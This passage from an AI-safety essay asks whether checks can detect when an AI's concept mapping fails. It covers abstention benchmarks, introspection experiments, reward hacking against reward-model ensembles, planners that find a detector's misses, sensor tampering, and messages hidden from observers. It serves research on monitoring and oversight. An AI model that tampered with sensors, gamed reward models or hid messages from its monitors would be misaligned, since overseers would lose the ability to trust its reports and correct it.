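*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of reasons to abstain. It collected 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six scenarios. The right-hand column relates these scenarios to the three abilities.

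| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Missing fact |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Missing fact |
| Underspecified context | The text lacks a necessary detail | Underspecified question |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | Underspecified question |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Close to concept failure |
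| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's viewpoint | Close to concept failure |

Questions with false premises and subjective questions resemble cases where a concept no longer applies, but differ from them. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, but the concept of winning a prize still applies. In subjective questions, people usually understand the concept and disagree about values.

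In one example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made similar questions from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. They measured how often each model abstained when it should have.

Models did well on questions with unknown answers but poorly in the other five scenarios. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowns to nearly zero on a medical one. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and they often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

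A small language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how current models behave. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, a category that includes resisting false premises.

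Part of the problem seems to be that models don't report limits they recognise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. If so, changing the reward should help, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it does. Its experiment paired solvable school mathematics problems with versions that lacked a necessary detail, so a model couldn't succeed by abstaining on everything.

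### Reports on internal states

A model can tell from the text that a question is underspecified if it reads carefully. When its translation of a human concept fails, the evidence may exist only in its activations, and it would then have to report on its own internal state to flag the failure.

Researchers test models' reports about their internal states by concept injection. They add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and then question the model about its state. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models have "a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", meaning that they sometimes answer such questions correctly. It cautions that injection is unlike anything models encounter in training or use, so the results may not carry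 over to natural conditions.

Injecting a concept may simply make the model more likely to mention it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) guards against this by injecting the concept only while the model processes the first turn of a conversation, then removing it before asking the question. The transcript is the same with and without the injection, so it contains no clue. The model's responses still carried information about whether the researchers had injected a concept, and which one, though only under some prompts. The paper also uses a more modest name for its result, "concept-specific intervention reporting".

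*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies a stricter standard with four criteria. A report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state. The dependence must be internal, which rules out a model inferring its state from its earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The paper argues that its experiments, which change hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, support a "functional metacognitive interpretation".

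A model could meet all four criteria and still not detect concept failure. Suppose its internal representation of "the diamond is safe" follows the footage, as in the human simulator. Asked about its state during a theft with a good fake, the model could report that it represents the diamond as safe. The report would be accurate, causal, internal and metacognitive, even though the diamond was gone. To detect the failure, the model would have to represent both how it reached the verdict and that this method doesn't work here. None of the injection experiments tests for that.

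Training can also shape self-reports. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its own circumstances, it most often expressed concern that its self-reports might not be valid, since it may answer positively only because of its training.

### Human hesitation and human mistakes

There is a good argument that capable language models already detect concept failure well. They learned their concepts from people, who often write about where concepts break down. Their training text includes court cases about surrogate mothers, arguments about whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship, and many sentences that begin "it depends what you mean by". A model that has learned to use "safe" from this text should also have learned when people become unsure about using the word. A current model asked about the vaporised diamond would probably explain the difficulty and ask what the owner cares about.

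The calibration result supports this argument. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text. If half of the people who discuss a case call the diamond safe, a well-calibrated model gives "safe" a probability of about one half. Its uncertainty would then follow human disagreement without anyone defining the concept or listing the edge cases.

Later training may remove some of that hesitation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models that imitate the raters learn the same preference. Kalai and colleagues also note that calibration can get worse during this training.

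The more serious objection is that a model which predicts human verdicts is a human simulator, so it reproduces human mistakes. Suppose 98 of 100 people who watch the footage of a good fake call the diamond safe, but only 50 of 100 say so about the vaporised diamond. A perfect predictor of human verdicts returns 0.98 for the fake and 0.5 for the vaporised diamond, with entropies of 0.14 bits and 1 bit. A test for high entropy would therefore flag the vaporised diamond but miss the fake, because human hesitation helps only when people can see a reason to hesitate.

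Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as another cause of false answers, since base models may replicate them, but their lower bounds assume error-free text. Later training does reduce some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But somebody has to know a belief is false to train it away, and nobody watching the footage knows about the fake.

Language models learn to do more than predict the majority's verdict, because their training text also explains what diamonds and glass are. A model that reads "there is a glass replica on the pedestal" will therefore answer that the diamond isn't safe. This supports the optimistic argument, but only where the relevant fact is given to the model in words. Otherwise, the model has to represent the fact in its activations and use it when applying the concept. Training on ordinary text doesn't reward this in situations that every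 human description gets wrong.

The optimistic argument therefore seems strongest for indeterminate states that people can describe, and weakest for states that people confidently misjudge.

### A test of concept failure

An experiment could test both claims if it separated concept failure from the other reasons to abstain. Every case would state all the relevant facts and ask a clear question. A panel of ordinary people and a panel of experts who understand every fact would each judge every case. The cases would fall into four groups.

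| Group | Example | Ordinary panel | Expert panel | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The diamond is on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | "Safe" |
| Strange but clear | A drone has carried the diamond to its owner's second vault | Safe | Safe | "Safe" |
| Indeterminate | The machine has vaporised the diamond until morning | Split | Split | "The concept doesn't settle this" |
| Misjudged | The stone looks perfect, but a log shows that it conducts heat like glass | Safe | Not safe | "Not safe" |

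The strange but clear cases show whether a model hedges whenever a story sounds odd. The misjudged cases show whether it applies the concept or predicts what ordinary people would answer. The researchers would also make versions of the ordinary cases that leave out a fact or put two diamonds in the vault. A model would pass only if it named the right problem, since "I'm not sure" would fit all of them.

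The expert panel needn't be large. Suppose a case counts as indeterminate if between 6 and 14 of 20 experts answer "safe". A case on which 95% of experts would agree falls in that range about once in 3,000 times, while a case that divides experts evenly falls in it 96% of the time. The experts would also need the option of answering that the question has no answer, because experts who confidently disagree are different from experts who are all unsure.

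The test would have to exclude famous puzzles, because a model could pass by repeating what philosophers have written about them. Researchers could use cases that arose after the training data ended, or teach the model an invented concept, as in Armstrong's factory of rubes and bleggs. They should also state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that exam-style guessing doesn't hide what the model can do.

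None of the experiments described above has this design. *AbstentionBench* comes closest with its false-premise and subjective questions, but it doesn't separate cases that divide experts from cases that only fool ordinary people. The proposed test is also limited because all of its cases are in words. Testing a predictor that represents a theft only in its activations would require cases where researchers know the internal state and the written description is misleading. Such a test would combine the misjudged cases with something like concept injection.

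## Arguments that no check can be fully reliable

There are three general reasons to think that every detector will miss some cases, even if a better one might avoid the failures in the experiments above. First, people build detectors from tested cases, so a detector can fail on new states just as the mapping can. Second, a system that searches for high-scoring states will tend to find the ones its detector misses. Third, two mechanisms might differ in a way that no feasible test reveals.

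### The detector has its own validity region

The regress argument has four premises.

1. People build a detector from tested cases, either by training it on them or by using them to set its threshold.
2. Tested cases only show how the detector behaves on similar states, so the detector has a validity region of its own.
3. People need the detector most in states unlike the tested ones, and those states may lie outside the detector's region too.
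4. A second detector that monitors the first has the same limitation, and so does a third.
5. Therefore no stack of detectors can guarantee that it will catch the mapping's errors.

Writing the detector by hand would avoid premise 1 but not the underlying problem. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) argue in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* that every model leaves out factors that could turn out to matter. A model in which the switch controls the lights works until the power goes out. Adding the power supply to the model still leaves out the filament in the bulb and the wire in the wall. Likewise, the rule "raise a flag if the weight on the pedestal changes" assumes the scale is working and nobody has recalibrated it.

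One reply is that the detector's task is easier than the mapping's, because the detector only has to output yes or no and can err on the side of caution. A detector that flags every state is certain to miss no errors, even without testing. So the regress argument rules out, at most, a guarantee of no misses from a detector that also leaves a useful share of states unflagged.

How cautious people can be depends on the task. ARC points out that in a case like the vault, a judge only needs to decide from a record of actions and observations whether tampering could be happening, not whether it is, and can reject anything "avoidably funny". This works if rejecting a plan does little harm, for example if the vault stays locked for another night. It doesn't work for a system that decides on emergency surgery, because refusing to operate can also kill the patient.

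The caution also has to cover states that nobody has seen. A classifier trained to separate normal examples from anomalous ones can label a distant state normal with high confidence because the state falls on the normal side of its boundary. A nearest-neighbour detector, however, flags anything far from the tested cases by construction.

Another reply is that "unlike anything tested" may be simpler to learn than the concept. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a person who has a set of numbers in mind and says that it includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. At least four rules fit these answers, and they differ on which other numbers belong.

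| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

The range "from 3 to 19" is easy to learn, and using it to reject 21 doesn't require knowing what the person meant. But if the person meant prime numbers, the second rule still wrongly accepts 9, because the range only protects against numbers that are unusual in size. The last rule avoids this mistake, but it is useless because it never accepts anything new.

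The reply therefore holds when the cases that cause errors are also new in some way the detector measures. A simple distance rule can then end the regress, because people can see what the rule does everywhere without testing more cases. The reply fails for the good fake if the detector measures only footage. Testing more cases of the same kind can't show whether the detector measures the right things.

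### A planner that finds the detector's misses

The regress argument treats new states as if they simply turned up. In the vault a planner chooses them, which makes things worse.

1. The planner considers many plans and picks the one with the highest score among those that the detector doesn't flag.
2. Some invalid plans score higher than every valid plan, because faked footage can look better than real footage.
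3. The detector misses at least one of these plans.
4. Therefore the planner picks an invalid plan.

Suppose the planner considers 1,000,000 plans, and 1,000 of them are invalid and score above every valid one. The detector catches 99% of the invalid plans and raises no false alarms, so its AUROC is at least 0.99. It leaves 10 invalid plans among the 999,010 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 100,000. But those 10 still have the highest scores, so a planner that picks the highest-scoring unflagged plan will pick an invalid one.

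If the detector misses each invalid plan independently with probability m, the chance that none slips through is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Miss rate | Invalid plans missed, on average | Chance that none slips through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

An even chance of safety therefore requires a miss rate of about 0.07%. If a planner considers ten times as many plans, with the same share of invalid ones, the detector's miss rate must be ten times lower to give the same odds. So a detector that is good enough for one planner may not be good enough for a stronger one.

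The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all 1,000 invalid plans use the same trick, the detector may catch all of them or none, so a 1% chance of missing the trick leaves a 99% chance of catching every plan. With 20 different tricks, each with an independent 1% chance of being missed, that falls to about 82%, so the number of distinct tricks matters more than the number of plans. But dependence can also increase the risk. If the mapping and the detector read the same activations, whatever misleads one may mislead the other, which would concentrate the detector's misses among the highest-scoring plans.

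Premise 2 can also be false. Suppose the score only records whether the diamond appears on camera. Locking the door then gets the maximum score, and the valid plans that work tie with the invalid ones. If nearly all the valid plans work and the planner breaks ties at random, the risk of choosing an invalid plan is again about one in 100,000. If the score also rewards sharper images or greater certainty, faked footage can outscore real footage.

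A planner can pick at random from, say, the best 1% of plans instead of always picking the top one. Taylor and colleagues describe planners of this kind, called quantilizers. In the example, the best 1% of the unflagged plans is about 9,990 plans, including the 10 invalid ones, so the risk is about 1 in 1,000. Without the detector, all 1,000 invalid plans would be among the best 10,000, and the risk would be 10%. Even with both measures, a vault's planner that picked one plan a night would have about a 31% chance of running an invalid plan within a year. Quantilizing also requires a set of actions in which a random choice is safe and the best 1% usually achieve the goal, and such a set is difficult to define.

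The flags are also evidence about the plans that aren't flagged. In the example, the detector flags 990 of the 1,000 highest-scoring plans and none of the other 999,000, which is a strong reason to distrust the ten unflagged plans at the top. A planner that discards flagged plans and takes the next best one ignores this evidence. It would be safer to stop whenever many of the highest-scoring plans are flagged. This doesn't help against a trick that the detector misses every time, because then there are no flags.

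### Conservative concepts

A narrow concept leaves a planner fewer invalid plans to find. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and then has to make one. The simplest rule that separates the examples from the counterexamples might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about.

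A conservative concept accepts as few cases as it can while staying simple. It can't be as narrow as possible, because then only the original 10,000 objects would count as screwdrivers. One suggestion is to accept only unambiguously positive cases, which would turn the ambiguity detectors discussed earlier into a way of defining the concept. Taylor and colleagues aren't sure that any single natural notion of conservatism exists between the simplest rule and the narrowest.

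If an AI stays close to known good examples, people don't have to foresee every failure. In Arbital's example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum doesn't teach it to avoid ricin. But if it stays close to five good burritos, it avoids both, since none of the five contained either poison. The entry adds that the concept has to cover what caused the images of the burritos, because a poisoned burrito looks the same as a good one. The same idea applies to plans. Buying ingredients and cooking them is a normal way to make a burrito, while building nanomachines is not, so the system could show the user the nanomachine step before taking it.

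Under strong optimisation, the planner will look for the strangest case that still counts as conservative. Arbital acknowledges this and suggests also flagging any plan that is the only conservative one with some special property the planner is looking for. This might not work, because every plan the AI makes is special in that the AI chose it. Narrow concepts also flag new defences, as mechanistic anomaly detection does.

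### Inverse reward design

Another approach is to make the planner uncertain about its own goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't assign it a sensible reward. They propose that the robot treat the function as evidence about what she wants, given the environment she had in mind.

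The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ counts features such as cells of grass and w holds their weights. If w* is what the engineer really wants, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count that w̃ would produce in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. That environment has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is 0. The reward she wrote therefore provides no evidence about the weight on lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as before.

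The robot also has to use this uncertainty. Suppose that the robot loses 1 point for each cell of dirt it crosses and that the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A straight path crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six cells of dirt.

| Lava weight | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 10 | 7 | −6 |
| Average | −3 | −6 |
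| Worst case | −13 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward walks into the lava, whereas one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. In simulations on test maps that were 5% lava, the worst-case planner entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. It also did well when it had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no label for lava.

All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which removed the information that the cell was new. A check on a concept mapping has the same problem, so it should read the AI's state directly and not just the mapping's output.

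Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name several limits of their method. The robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as "a giant pot of gold", so they expect it will need to ask the designer questions. The method also requires one of the candidate rewards to be close to the right one. If the robot described terrain by its colour and used a linear reward, there would probably be no good candidate. The results of worst-case planning also changed substantially depending on which outcome the researcher set to zero.

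Inverse reward design answers the argument from selection if every trick gets a low score from at least one candidate reward function. If some trick scores well under all of them, a planner that maximizes worst-case reward will find it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on language models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because the language model exploits errors in the reward model. A natural remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different errors.

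Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. On each task, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

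Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. Summaries picked from a set of candidates were judged better than the original model's 85.3% of the time when a single large reward model picked them, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

Ensembles of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five hacks that every member of the ensemble rewarded. For example, about 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's human preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between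 good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Training moves the language model toward answers unlike that data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If J judges each have an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then the variance of the average error is

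σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

When the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505σ², about the same as averaging just under two independent judges.

Disagreement between the judges measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose we lower the true quality of an answer by a point and raise every judge's error on it by a point. All the scores stay the same, so anything computed from them is the same in both cases. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information about the answer's quality. The same limit applies to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which lowers the reward wherever reward models or annotators disagree.

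The effect of selection can grow slowly, however. If a search picks the best of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the average amount by which the score overstates the winner's quality is at most

b + √(2v ln K)

where b is a constant offset for the question and v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. Going from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 raises the second term by only about 41%. The result assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve. A plan that fakes all the cameras is a rare and enormous error, which is what this assumption excludes. The planner's candidates must also come from a distribution on which the judges are calibrated, or remain calibrated as the planner adapts, and training against the judges makes that hard to ensure.

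Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on combining several reward models or judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the original model's outputs, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models helps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of models judged a language model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The panel's reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one judge.

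Ensembles reduce the number of tricks that work, but a planner that keeps searching can still find one that fools every member. A check on a concept mapping should be harder to exploit if its errors have different causes from the mapping's errors. For example, a pressure plate under the diamond probably helps more than adding a fifth probe on the same activations.

### Mechanisms that no test can tell apart

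Under the arguments so far, a perfect detector could exist even if nobody knew how to build it. Christiano considers the worse possibility that no efficient detector exists.

1. An AI's predictor may produce the same output by two different mechanisms, one that people want and one that they don't.
2. For some pairs of mechanisms, no efficient test can tell which one produced a given output.
3. A check has to be efficient enough to run.
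4. Therefore no check can work for such a pair.

His best illustration of premise 2 is the Fermat test for whether a number is prime. To check a number n, the test picks a random smaller number a and passes n if aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. But a few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1 all divide 561 − 1.

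Suppose people invented the idea of a prime number to explain why some numbers pass the Fermat test, and then asked an AI to find a prime with some additional property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, a search that relies on the test may return a Carmichael number. In the vault example, footage of the diamond corresponds to passing the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number.

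Tests better than Fermat's can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so the two are not an example of indistinguishable mechanisms. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number below n whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, the only such numbers are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 67, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, so 561 isn't prime. But we can imagine a world in which training finds the Fermat test and nothing finds a better one.

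Christiano says he doesn't know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. He still doubts that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable, for two reasons.

The claim is very strong because it covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it, particularly while nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms". Some circuits also show that a hidden structure exists without revealing what it is. For example, a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors.

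**Finding the better test may be much harder than finding the first one.** Rabin–Miller is more complicated than the Fermat test, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. People knew about the Fermat test long before they found reliable, efficient primality tests in the 1970s. A general method for extending a learned test would have to make the same discovery without using any facts about numbers.

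He guesses there is about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Nobody has formulated such a version, so the estimate is mostly useful as a sign of how uncertain the claim's main proponent is.

Cryptography has similar results. A system that knows someone's public key can hide encrypted messages in the random-looking parts of a picture, and even an observer smarter than the system can't detect them without the private key.

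If indistinguishable mechanisms exist, they are a problem for other approaches besides mechanistic anomaly detection. Training an AI to report tampering honestly would also fail, because training can't find an algorithm that doesn't exist. Interpretability would fail for the same reason, however well people understood the network. The AI would in some sense not "know" whether it was tampering. Christiano warns that such a case can still be an alignment failure, because the AI could still disempower people.

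### Ways round an undetectable difference

Christiano suggests three ways to prevent tampering even if some mechanisms are indistinguishable.

The most direct approach is to make tampering harder than doing the job. People could install many redundant sensors, have other AI systems look for weaknesses in them, and watch for plans that delegate tampering to someone else. This may work for a long time, but there are two worries. If the predictor treats a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a database, then anyone who takes over the database can always fake the readings. And if the most capable AI systems would tamper whenever they could, people's safety would depend on a balance of physical power.

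A weaker requirement is that tampering with the sensors can't happen by accident. A planner that succeeds in tampering would then have to be aiming at it, so the part of the AI that proposes plans might represent the difference between tampering and doing the job, even if the predictor doesn't. Christiano sees this last step as the main obstacle, because a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing the two. The primality example doesn't easily carry over to proposers, which is some reason for hope.

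The last idea is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, design detectors that work whenever the AI meets that definition, and then verify that it does. For example, developers could track how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about events in the world, and treat growing difficulty as a warning. This is the vaguest of the three ideas, and the check on the AI's understanding could itself be outside its validity region.

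### Settling on an answer or keeping up with change

Tampering isn't needed for a mapping to fail, because the world can change too. Kummerfeld and Danks describe how this happened to the cod fishery off Newfoundland. Fishery scientists couldn't count the cod, so they estimated the population from how many fish the boats caught for a given effort:

catch per unit of effort = q × fish

The scientists assumed that q was constant, and from 1962 to 1974 their estimates were good. Then boats got better equipment, crews learned the area, and the shrinking population gathered in dense pockets. Catches stayed high as the fish disappeared. Separate scientific surveys gave much lower estimates, so the scientists averaged the two, but the result was still far too high. The fishery collapsed in 1992, and by 2013 the cod were at less than 1% of their original number.

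Kummerfeld and Danks prove that when the right model can change, any method of estimating it from data faces a trade-off between consistency and diligence. A consistent method's estimate gets arbitrarily close to the right model as data accumulate, provided that model never changes. A diligent method has some chance of finding the new model within a fixed amount of new data after a change, however much old data it has already seen.

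Suppose a quantity has averaged 0 and suddenly starts to average 1. The average of all measurements is consistent but not diligent, because the more old measurements it includes, the more slowly it adjusts. It takes about 9,000 new measurements to reach 0.9 after 1,000 old ones, and 9 million after a million. The average of the last 100 measurements is diligent, because it contains only new data once 100 measurements have been made after the change. But it isn't consistent, because it keeps fluctuating even if nothing changes.

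Under the theorem, no statistical estimator can be both consistent and responsive to real changes, except in special cases. A consistent method must learn to ignore a short run of odd data, since such runs sometimes occur by chance. With enough old data, it will also ignore a run that comes from a real change. The exception is when some observation would be impossible unless the model had changed. If the camera and the pressure plate could never disagree in normal operation, one disagreement would prove that something had changed.

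A detector that learns what is normal therefore has to trade slow responses to change, which come from weighting all past data equally, against the extra false alarms that come from using only recent data. Kummerfeld and Danks recommend choosing according to how much harm each error would do. An engineer can also run both methods and flag states when they differ by more than chance would explain. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it produces a warning rather than a single estimate. In the example, if individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the average of the last 100 normally stays within about 0.3 of the long-run average, so a jump to 1 would be obvious.

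No method of this kind detects a change that leaves the data looking the same. The cod scientists could have detected the change in their case because the surveys didn't match the catches.

### Which arguments threaten practical use

The regress argument and the trade-off between consistency and diligence rule out only a perfect check. A useful check can't come with a guarantee, but people can make it safer by accepting more false alarms. This may be enough in applications where rejecting a state loses little. If rejecting a state loses a lot, false alarms could still make a check impractical, but that depends on the application and not on these arguments.

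If the good and bad mechanisms were indistinguishable, the problem would be much more serious, because extra caution would help only if people rejected both. At present, this possibility is a reason to doubt that any method will work in every case. Without an example from a trained network, it gives little reason to expect ordinary detectors to fail this way.

Of these arguments, the one from selection already matters in practice. Selection happens with reward models in ordinary training, and a planner needs to find only one case that the detector misses. The same detector could therefore be good enough for a system that meets new states by accident and useless for one that searches for states with high scores. Its error rate on random states is a poor guide to the second case, so engineers should test it on plans from the strongest planner they have and treat flags on the top-ranked plans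 as a reason to stop.
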